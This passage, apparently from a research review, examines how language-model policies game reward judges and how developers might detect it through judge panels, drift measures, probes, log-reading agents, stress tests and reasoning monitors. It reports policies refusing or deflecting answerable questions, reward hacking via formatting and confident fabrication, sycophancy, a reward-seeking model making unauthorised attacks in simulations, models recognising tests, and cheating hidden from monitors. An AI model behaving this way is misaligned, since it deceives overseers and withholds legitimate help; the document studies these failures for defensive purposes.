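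The pattern holds across many more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to err together.

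More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for whether the same company had built them. On the first leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 2 percentage points when two models came from the same company, and by more than 5 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Replacing every judge on a panel with a more accurate model can therefore reduce each judge's errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

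Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not just their top choices.

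Goel and colleagues tested whether this similarity affects judging, using nine judges and 39 other models. The judges marked free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge can therefore overrate a policy because they share misconceptions, even before the policy is trained against that judge.

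*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. At that level, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research and may not be directly comparable.

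Most of these tests involve choosing among fixed options, while a reward loop usually needs scores for open-ended answers. Afrin and Shihab measured continuous scores and found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their estimate may be too low, because it used another learned judge as a noisy anchor.

### Panels as the training reward

A developer who trains on a panel has to combine its scores into one number. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the disagreement. The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

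| Answer | Five judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Trick that fools one judge | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
| Trick that fools every judge | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

When the judges' scores are averaged, one badly fooled judge is enough to rank a trick above the good answer. The other two rules prevent this, but under all three, the trick that fools every judge ranks first.

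Coste and colleagues trained a panel of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model labelled the training pairs and provided the gold reward, which served as the measure of an answer's true quality. In some experiments, the researchers made the labels noisy by reversing a quarter of them. When the panel chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when labels were noisy. There was no overoptimisation when answers were ranked by the panel's lowest score, or by its mean score minus a penalty for disagreement, but there was when they were ranked by the mean alone and labels were noisy.

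Under reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to do so. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The experiment favoured panels because judges trained on randomly reversed labels do not all learn to prefer the same kind of bad answer. They can all learn the same preference if the labels come from human raters who share a bias.

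Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

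Panels of judges with different pretraining worked better than panels whose judges differed only in the final stage of training, and both worked better than single judges. Neither kind of panel stopped reward hacking, because all their members shared some errors. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats, while summarisers wrote too little when rewarded for factual consistency and too much when rewarded for general quality. Taking the panel's lowest score, which is a cautious way to handle disagreement, also did worse than the other ways of combining scores.

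A more recent comparison suggests that panels of judges differing only by seed have limited benefits. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained policies against panels of four such judges and against a single judge made by merging several specialised parts. Policies trained against the merged judge generally reached higher gold rewards, though these still fell after their peak. The judges were weak, with the panels choosing the preferred answer in only about 55% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, so the result may not hold for better judges.

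In their rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues tried a more varied panel, rewarding a Qwen policy with the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen judge and one from a Llama judge. The policy won 61.4% of its comparisons with the starting model, down from 66.6% when the Qwen judge alone set the reward. The fall is uncertain because the panel condition had only two runs, whose win rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

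The gold reward, however, rose from 1.67 to 1.78 standard deviations above the reference average, and the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.22. The average answer grew from 424 to 728 tokens. A shared preference for length could explain this, since both judges rewarded extra length more than the gold reward did in the study's other runs, and taking the minimum cannot remove a preference that both judges have. The language models that decided the comparisons might instead have undervalued the longer answers. The study had no human readers, who could have shown which explanation was right.

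Panels can still be worth using. Suppose a policy writes K answers and the panel picks the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, leaving aside any constant offset and assuming errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's,

expected overrating of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v · ln K)

where v is the variance of the mean's error when errors are normal. With 32 answers and an error variance of 1, the limit is 2.63 for one judge, 2.17 for five judges with a correlation of 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent judges. The theorem does not cover a policy and judge that keep changing together in training.

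They also tested five real judges on grade-school mathematics, with 32 answers to each of 120 problems. The answer with the highest mean score from the panel was correct for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule for combining the scores did reliably better than the mean. Only 3% of the model-written answers were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

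### Disagreement in a settled loop

Training can exploit an error that judges share without changing how much they disagree. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and five judges have the errors in the 0.6 row of the earlier table. If a loop favours answers with a high panel mean, the noise formula from Gao and colleagues implies that about 60% (1/1.68) of the gain in score is real quality, 36% is shared error and 5% comes from the judges' own errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a judge's distance from the panel mean is independent of that mean, so expected disagreement stays at 0.32 however high the scores go.

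In practice, judges often disagree more as training proceeds. Eisenstein and colleagues had their reward models rank five answers to each prompt every 2,000 training steps. Agreement between the rankings fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had been pretrained differently. The models had learned to give similar scores to familiar answers, but their preference data did not determine how they should score new ones.

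Wang and colleagues saw a similar warning sign in their targeted audits, where the share of answers flagged rose from 5% to 8.2% even though flagged answers could be fined.

Rising disagreement shows that the policy's answers are no longer the kind that the judges' training led them to agree on. The policy may have found a trick, or it may have learned to solve problems it used to fail. Steady or falling disagreement is just as ambiguous, because the judges may agree on a good answer or on a bad one that fools them all.

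Variance also doesn't show which judge disagrees with the others, or in which direction. If the judge that supplies the reward scores an answer 2 and four others score it 0, D is 0.64. D is also 0.64 if the rewarding judge scores the answer −2, although the policy would learn to exploit only the first error. A monitor should therefore also record the rewarding judge's score minus the average of the others. If this difference keeps growing during training, the policy is probably exploiting something specific to that judge.

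Disagreement among judges can be a good guide to their errors on answers that no policy has optimised. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI items where they were unanimous and 36.9% of those where at least one dissented. Checking only the disputed items would have found about 90% of the panel's mistakes. With independent judges, the expected rate of unanimous errors would have been about 0.02%.

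Disagreement could flag far fewer than 90% of faults if the panel provided the reward. Suppose 10% of a starting policy's faulty answers fool all five judges and the other 90% fool only judge A. A fooled judge scores an answer 0.5 too high, and the faulty answers are otherwise alike. If judge A alone supplies the reward, both types gain 0.5, so their proportions stay the same and disagreement can still flag 90% of faults.

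If the reward is the panel's mean score, answers that fool everyone gain 0.5 and answers that fool only judge A gain 0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula for the settled policy multiplies their probabilities by exp(5) = 148 and exp(1) = 2.7 before rescaling. Answers that fool the whole panel then make up 86% of the faults, and disagreement can flag only the other 14%. The panel would still leave fewer faults overall, which is a good reason to train on it, but a developer who does so needs another way to check the result.

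Suppose, for illustration, that disagreement rises among judges used only for monitoring in 60% of misaligned loops and 35% of good ones. If the initial estimate of the probability of misalignment is 30%, a rise would increase it to 42%, and no rise would reduce it to 21%. If the same judges also supply the reward, and the reward penalises disagreement, a rise might occur in only 15% of misaligned loops and 10% of good ones. Seeing no rise would then reduce the estimate only from 30% to 29%.

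Disputed answers are a sensible place to start reading, but developers should not spend the whole labelling budget on them. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by disagreement improved reward models no more than choosing them at random. To find a shared blind spot, developers have to label answers on which the panel agrees, including many with high scores.

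## Tracking drift in the model's behaviour

Gold rewards, human readers and panels of judges all rate the quality of answers. Developers can also measure what the policy does, without rating it, and compare the result with what an earlier version did. *Behavioural drift* is the change in what a policy does on a fixed set of prompts, measured against a fixed earlier version. For any measure m, such as the share of answers that contain a list,

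drift at step t = m(πₜ) − m(π_ref)

where πₜ is the current policy and π_ref is the reference version. Both must answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

Many drift measures are just counts, so they can reveal a trick that fools every judge on a panel. But counts don't show whether a change is an improvement.

### Choosing the reference

The easiest comparison, between the latest checkpoint and the one before it, tests whether training has converged. At a fixed point, another round of training leaves the policy unchanged, so the difference is near zero however far the policy has moved since training began.

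The table follows the invented loop at β = 0.3 when each round applies the KL penalty against the previous round's policy.

| Round | Inventions | Change since the previous round | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | +8 points | +8 points |
| 3 | 49% | +20 points | +44 points |
| 6 | 90% | +8 points | +85 points |
| 10 | 99% | +0.7 points | +94 points |

A developer who looked only at the change since the previous round could not tell round 1 from round 6, and would think round 10 was the safest. The KL divergence in the training log can mislead in the same way. In round 10 it is 0.002 when measured against the previous round's policy and 2.9 against the starting policy, so developers need to know which one their software records.

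The best reference for measuring drift is usually the model from just before the reward loop began. Developers should keep its weights, not just its old answers, so they can run it on new prompts later. The version currently in use is a helpful second reference because it shows what a release would change for users. But comparing each release only with the one before it lets small changes accumulate. If a team accepts any release that raises the refusal rate by less than 5 percentage points, ten releases that each add 4 points will all pass, and the rate will have risen by 40 points.

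### What to measure

KL divergence is the broadest measure of drift. Developers can estimate it by sampling N answers from the current policy and comparing how probable each one is under the two versions:

KL ≈ (1/N) · Σ [log πₜ(yᵢ) − log π₀(yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the answer to prompt i and π₀ is the starting policy. The result is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have a larger divergence, and dividing by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. The estimate can detect changes that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show what they are.

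Narrower measures do reveal drift in the model's behaviour. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say its most common form is amplifying surface features such as length, formatting, politeness and agreement with the user. The table lists measures for several of these features and for some less superficial ones.

| Measure | How to take it | When a change may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
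| Length | Average number of tokens, and its spread | The extra text adds something useful |
| Format | Share of answers with headings, lists or bold text | The content suits the layout |
| Variety | Number of distinct answers to the same prompt, and similarity of answers to different prompts | The question has one right answer |
| Refusals and deflections | Share of answerable, harmless questions that get no answer | The policy used to guess |
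| Agreement with a false suggestion | Extra wrong answers when the user proposes one | Rarely |
| Invention | Share of questions about nonexistent things that get made-up details | Rarely, unless the user asked for fiction |

Some of these measures would have revealed failures described earlier. The Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained was refusing ordinary requests while its gold score rose. Counting refusals would have shown the change without anyone judging the excuses. Checking whether answers varied across prompts would have caught the self-trained mathematics model that gave the same final answer to nearly every question.

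The counting method also has to stay the same. If a language model sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals, developers should use the same model and instructions to label both versions' answers, and check some of the labels by hand. With 300 prompts, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so detecting small drifts takes more prompts.

Drift of this kind is common in released models. In their rent-seeking study, Wang and colleagues counted structured formatting at three training stages in three series of open models (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3). The share of answers that used it rose by 24, 23 and 15 points, respectively, when developers trained the models on preference pairs. It then stayed flat through the last stage, which used exact checks to set rewards. Preference training probably encouraged the formatting, but the counts don't measure whether users were worse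 off.

### Telling drift from misalignment

Learning anything useful also changes behaviour, so the amount of drift alone doesn't show whether a loop has settled on misaligned behaviour. In the invented case at β = 0.1, the loop with the flawed judge settles on a policy with a KL divergence of 1.02 from its starting policy and a true value of 0.41. With an accurate judge, the divergence is almost the same, at 1.01, but the true value is 0.78.

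Real loops show the same thing with length. In the rent-seeking study, a Qwen policy's answers averaged 224 tokens before training and 424 after training against a Qwen judge. Training the same policy on the gold reward itself made its answers even longer, at 525 tokens. A length penalty kept answers close to their original length in short pilot runs, but cut them to 152 tokens over the full 600 steps. That policy won 60% of its comparisons with the starting model, against 67% without the penalty. Some of the extra length was evidently useful rather than padding, at least to the language models that judged those comparisons.

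Developers therefore need to judge separately whether each change is good or bad. For length or format, they can show people pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature, without indicating which version wrote them. They can also use a *probe*, a set of prompts for which the right behaviour is known in advance. For example, a probe might ask about the provisions of a law that does not exist. An honest policy should not describe them, so developers can count a rise in answers that do as bad without further judgement.

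This difference affects how strong a result is as evidence. Suppose answers grow by half in 80% of misaligned loops and 60% of good ones. Seeing such growth would raise a 30% estimate of misalignment only to 36%. Suppose also that invention on a probe rises by at least 10 points in 50% of misaligned loops and 5% of good ones. Seeing that rise would increase the 30% estimate to 81%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to 18%. These rates are illustrative, but a probe should generally separate good loops from misaligned ones better than a token count does.

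### Invention, deflection and sycophancy under two judges

Wang and colleagues tested their policies with two sets of questions. One set covered 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, with names built from random syllables, such as the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014. An honest answer would be that the model could not verify the item.

The other set had 300 factual questions, each in four forms. The user asked the plain question, suggested a wrong answer, doubted the right answer or suggested the right answer. To measure sycophancy, the researchers took the answers that committed to either the correct answer or the suggested wrong one, and calculated

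follow shift = share wrong after a wrong suggestion − share wrong on the plain question

A language model from another family labelled the responses. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and found one borderline error. The figures for trained policies are averages over three seeds after 600 steps.

| Policy | Judge in training | Plain questions correct | Plain questions unanswered | Invents details | Follow shift |
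|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% | 60 points |

Policies trained against the Qwen judge answered nearly everything and invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama judge left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

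Under the Llama judge, both policies invented less because they had largely stopped answering. Invention fell from 83% to 17% in the Qwen policy and from 95% to 30% in the Llama policy, but the share of plain questions they answered correctly also fell, from 41% to 21% and from 35% to 2% respectively. The invention probe alone would have made this look like a large gain in honesty. Developers should therefore pair a probe for each fault with one for the opposite fault, in this case by asking questions that do have answers.

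KL divergence would not have distinguished the two outcomes either. The two Qwen policies ended 112 and 119 nats from their starting point, although one made things up nearly every time and the other mostly deflected.

The judges' scores explain much of the pattern. On the starting models' answers, the Qwen judge scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama judge scored the two about equally on the Qwen model's answers, and after training it preferred deflection. The scores explain the Llama policy's behaviour less well. The Llama judge scored inventions 0.56 standard deviations higher on that model's starting answers, but training still made them much rarer. The comparison covered only invention and honest uncertainty, so another kind of response, such as advice on where to look, may have scored higher than either.

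Sycophancy changed little, with the follow shift staying within 9 points of its starting value for every combination of policy and judge. The estimate for the Llama policy with the Llama judge is very uncertain, though, because that policy rarely committed to an answer. Following a wrong suggestion lowered the gold reward by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations but barely changed the judges' scores, so training did little to encourage or discourage it. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a judge that rewards agreement, which fits OpenAI's account of how users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

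Sycophancy drifted little during training, but it was high throughout. Before training, a wrong suggestion already raised the share of wrong answers by 57 and 64 points, and the trained policies were about as easily misled. A comparison with the starting policy cannot reveal a fault that the starting policy already has. Invention was also very common from the start, so the Llama policy drifted by only 5 points even though it ended up inventing details every time. Developers should therefore report the level of each behaviour alongside its drift. If training with a better judge would have removed the sycophancy, its persistence is a sign that the loop has settled below the reachable baseline.

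Models larger than these may invent less at the start. The researchers also kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so the probes cannot show when the changes happened.

### Finding the step at which a trick takes hold

To study the timing, researchers need to know which trick the policy will learn. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged this by building a known bias into the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores an answer against a rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature:

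proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words or phrases, a warm conversational tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with one feature per run. The policy learned the trick in six of the eight runs.

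The researchers dated the *onset* of hacking with two signals. The reward gap is the average difference between the proxy and clean rewards, which here equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. *Shortcut prevalence* is the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 that show the feature, as detected by fixed text patterns. The onset is the first step at which both signals, averaged over neighbouring steps, reach their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried every combination of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the twelve resulting steps as the onset and reported the full range.

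Neither signal requires the clean reward to fall, so this definition identifies when the trick spreads rather than when quality drops. In a real loop, nobody has the clean reward, but developers can use the same method to track how common a suspected trick is among high-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm or reassuring closings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
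| Medical | A stock closing phrase | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words related to "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The *odds ratio* in the last column measures whether the feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

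odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds among unsuccessful ones

The odds ratio divides the odds that a successful answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83) = 0.54. When the ratio is near or above 1, training that favours good answers also preserves or spreads the feature, so the policy soon has many chances to earn the bonus. When it is well below 1, learning the task makes the feature less common. The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

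With only six runs, this evidence is suggestive at best. The feature with the highest ratio was not the first to take hold, and how common a feature was at the start could also matter. The researchers suggest that rarity explains why the other two runs never showed hacking. The size of the bonus also had an effect. For the stock closing phrase, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

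A single check can miss behaviour that appears late. A developer who examined the self-praise runs at step 400 would have found little wrong. Behaviour can also spread quickly. The stock closing phrase went from 20% prevalence at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so checkpoints saved every 100 steps would have shown only a jump. The three-part layout spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Even when told to use that layout, the untrained model managed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

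The medical runs also show why a comparison with the starting model is not enough. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained with the clean judge alone scored 47.4. The policy that learned the stock phrase scored 44.4 and the one that learned the warm closings scored 43.2, both slightly above the starting model but below the cleanly trained policy. The policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the starting model. These appear to be single runs, so the small differences are uncertain.

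### Reading the logs for an unknown trick

A developer usually doesn't know which feature to count. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an agent to look for tricks in a training log, using a language model with tools for searching and analysing text. The log contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and visible scores, but not the clean reward or the name of the trick. In the successful searches, the agent compared early and late answers, guessed which feature had changed, counted that feature at several training steps and searched more closely where the count was rising.

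The agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the three-part layout, where the estimate still fell within the reference range. The agent cost about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also detected hacking every time, but their estimates of when it began were less accurate.

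Simpler monitors, which read one training step at a time, missed three of the six runs, including every medical run, where the tricks included a polite closing phrase that would look innocent in a single answer. Showing the monitors the scores did not help. The monitors read only three answers at each of 16 steps, about a sixteenth as much text as the agent read, so some of the agent's advantage may have come from reading more rather than from comparing steps.

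The agent's explanations were also less reliable than its dates. One version dated the self-praise in the medical run to within one step but described it as a formatting trick. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might have changed the wrong part of the judge.

The more serious gap is that the researchers did not test any detector for false alarms on the two runs without hacking. A detector that raised an alarm for every log would also have detected hacking in all six runs. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate how much an alarm should change the estimated probability that a loop is misaligned. Developers who want to use such an agent could first try it on logs from loops with exact rewards, where they can check whether the policy really improved.

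In an exploratory run with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the trick but dated its start to step 631 instead of step 116. Those two checkpoints may be enough to show that a converged policy has learned a misaligned behaviour, but a developer who wants to go back to a version from before the behaviour began also needs the checkpoints in between.

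### Choosing the prompts

A measure of drift covers only the prompts in its set, and a policy can change a great deal on other prompts. The clearest measurements of this come from ordinary fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers instead of scores. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly in unrelated conversations. Mixing harmless examples into the training data appears to prevent this.

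Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%. The questions were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the added instruction.

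The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on harmless examples reduced the problem. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the Python instruction. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

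A related pattern appeared when Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a reward loop to train a large model on many tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated agentic tests, the model was willing to do serious harm to get a high score. It made unauthorised attacks in those simulations, which the version from before this training never did. But it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and ordinary evaluations of its behaviour gave little sign of the change.

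A test set of only general chat questions can miss the most important drift. The set should also include held-out prompts with the same format, topics and system instructions as the training prompts, and tasks with a visible score if the training had them. Developers should report results separately for each kind of prompt, because a large change on a tenth of the prompts can barely change the overall average.

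Testing on prompts that resemble the training is necessary for detecting misalignment, but not sufficient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that an aligned policy and a purely reward-seeking one can behave identically throughout training if the reward-seeking policy correctly predicts what the grader wants. Telling them apart requires situations in which the grader and the user want different things. Even then, a model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that models can recognise a test, but not how often they do.

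Realistic and varied probes should be harder for the model to recognise, and new probes are less likely to have leaked into the training data. Because developers have kept the starting model, they can replace prompts and still measure drift by running the new prompts on both versions. For the invention probe, they may only need to generate new names for laws and towns that do not exist.

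## Testing what earns the score

Measures of drift can show that a policy now uses more headings or invents more details, but not whether those changes raised its score. To find out, developers can keep an answer's content fixed, change something else about it and have the judge score it again. They can also compare how the policy produced answers with the same score or the same quality.

At a good fixed point, the score should depend on the content. Turning a bulleted list into a paragraph should barely change it, while replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower it. Suppose the judge in the invented case gives a confident fabrication 0.9 and the same fabrication in tentative wording 0.6. The confident wording then adds 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 by which the confident fabrication outscores a correct answer.

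One such result does not show that a loop has gone wrong, because a judge may favour confidence or headings before training begins. It is more useful to measure how much of the score gained during training depends on the feature.

### Removing a feature and rescoring

The rent-seeking study by Wang and colleagues estimated this directly. For each answer, the unbacked reward ρ is the raw gap described earlier, z_p − z_g. A rewriting rule removes one feature and keeps the rest of the text word for word. The share of unbacked reward that the feature carries is

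share = mean of [ρ(original) − ρ(rewrite)] / mean growth in ρ since training began

Suppose an answer has a judge score of 2.0 and a gold reward of 1.2, and removing its headings lowers them to 1.6 and 1.1. The unbacked reward, which is the judge score minus the gold reward, falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the headings account for 0.3 of it. If unbacked reward has grown by 1.0 on average, the headings account for 30% of that growth. The gold reward is necessary because headings can help readers, and a fall in the judge score alone would not show whether they were useful or just decoration.

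To decide which features to remove, the researchers collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal gold rewards but very different judge scores. A language model described the differences, and the researchers grouped these into categories. They then wrote eight rules for removing formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, stock phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources. They checked samples by hand and tightened several rules, but about 13% of the sentences that the disclaimer rule removed were still not disclaimers.

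The table shows the shares after 600 steps. The researchers estimated the length column separately by comparing answers that different seeds gave to the same prompt at the same step.

| Policy | Judge | All eight rules | Formatting alone | Associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| Llama | Qwen | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen | Llama | 6% | 4% or less | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 9% | 4% or less | 22% |

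Formatting alone can exceed the total because some rules have negative shares. The length figures are correlational and overlap with formatting, so the columns cannot simply be added together. The researchers estimate that the rules and length together account for at most about half of the unbacked reward.

For the Qwen policy and Qwen judge, the formatting share rose from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600. Formatting carried no unbacked reward when the same kind of judge only picked the best of the starting policy's answers, so the policy had learned in training to gain unbacked reward through formatting.

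The explained share does not measure how badly a policy behaves, so a small share should not reassure developers. The two policies trained against the Llama judge had the lowest shares, 6% and 9%, although they deflected most factual questions. Rewriting rules that leave the remaining text unchanged cannot turn a deflection into an answer, so they miss this kind of fault. Rewriting does help developers find which habits the judge scores too highly.

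The rescoring matters because a feature can appear alongside unbacked reward without causing it, as concluding summaries did. Of the descriptions that mentioned these summaries, 91% placed them in the answer with more unbacked reward, which made them look like a trick. But removing them usually lowered the gold reward more than it lowered the judge's score.

### Comparing sensitivity to form and to content

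Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two kinds of change to each answer and compare their effects. Their statistic is

G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε)

where

- Δ_form is the average fall in the judge's score over five rewrites that change only the layout;
- Δ_content is the average fall over five rewrites that paraphrase the text or extract its key points, but keep the layout;
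- ε is a small constant.

An answer with G above 0.6 counts as gaming the judge. Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the original meaning too much, and people judged 87% of a sample of rewrites to be equivalent to the originals.

The formula can put G outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper gives for it, and this happens in the paper's own example. A legitimate answer has score falls of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. An answer that exploits formatting has falls of 0.31 and −0.12, the second being negative because paraphrasing raised the score, so G is about 1.6. If the second figure were −0.32, G would be about −31 and the answer would pass the test.

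A deeper problem is that the test changes the content only by paraphrasing it. A judge that follows content should give a faithful paraphrase the same score, so Δ_content should be near zero even for a sound answer. If the score fell by 0.02 when the layout changed and by 0.005 when the content was paraphrased, G would be about 0.8, and the test would flag an answer whose score hardly depends on layout. Developers would learn more by damaging the content, for example by planting a false date or deleting a step, and checking that the score drops.

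The accuracy reported for the stress test is poor evidence that the test works. On 2,156 labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments, Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and 81.7% recall (the share of real cases that the test flags). *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported exactly those figures, on the same number of episodes, for six detectors that looked for other signs, such as unusual sequences of actions.

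The language-model evidence comes from 1,200 instances that three people labelled across four tasks. The headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall match the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper reports 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the complete system, which combines the stress test with two other detectors. Removing the stress test lowered the system's F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, so the stress test helped but did not account for most of the performance.

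As with human readers, most flags are false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 75% of gamed answers and wrongly flags 6% of sound ones, roughly as this system does. If 20% of a misaligned loop's answers are gamed, the detector flags about 20% of that loop's answers. If 1% of a good loop's answers are gamed, the detector flags about 7%, and nearly nine in ten of those flags are false. Developers should compare the flagged share with that of the starting policy instead of treating each flag as a confirmed case of gaming.

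The stress test also misses most tricks that don't depend on formatting. Akter and colleagues built 150 examples each of confident fabrication, agreement with the user's mistakes and made-up citations. On its own, the test caught 12% to 18% of them, compared with 76% of formatting tricks. A detector that tracked the correlation between judge and human scores caught 67% to 71%, but it needs human scores. The invented loop's main fault is confident fabrication, so it would probably pass a formatting stress test.

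### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of cheating. This works best when the model has to work out how to cheat in writing. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. Some hints gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. A 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the cheating when the hint required calculation, but did poorly when the Qwen model could copy the answer.

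The written reasoning can also be a justification the policy adds afterwards. In one of the study's loops, a faulty checker accepted any negative number. The policy learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer, which left the monitor little to detect. On programming problems with a leaked solution, the policy's reasoning made the copied program look like its own work, and the monitor's F1 stayed below 0.1 for a three-billion-parameter model.

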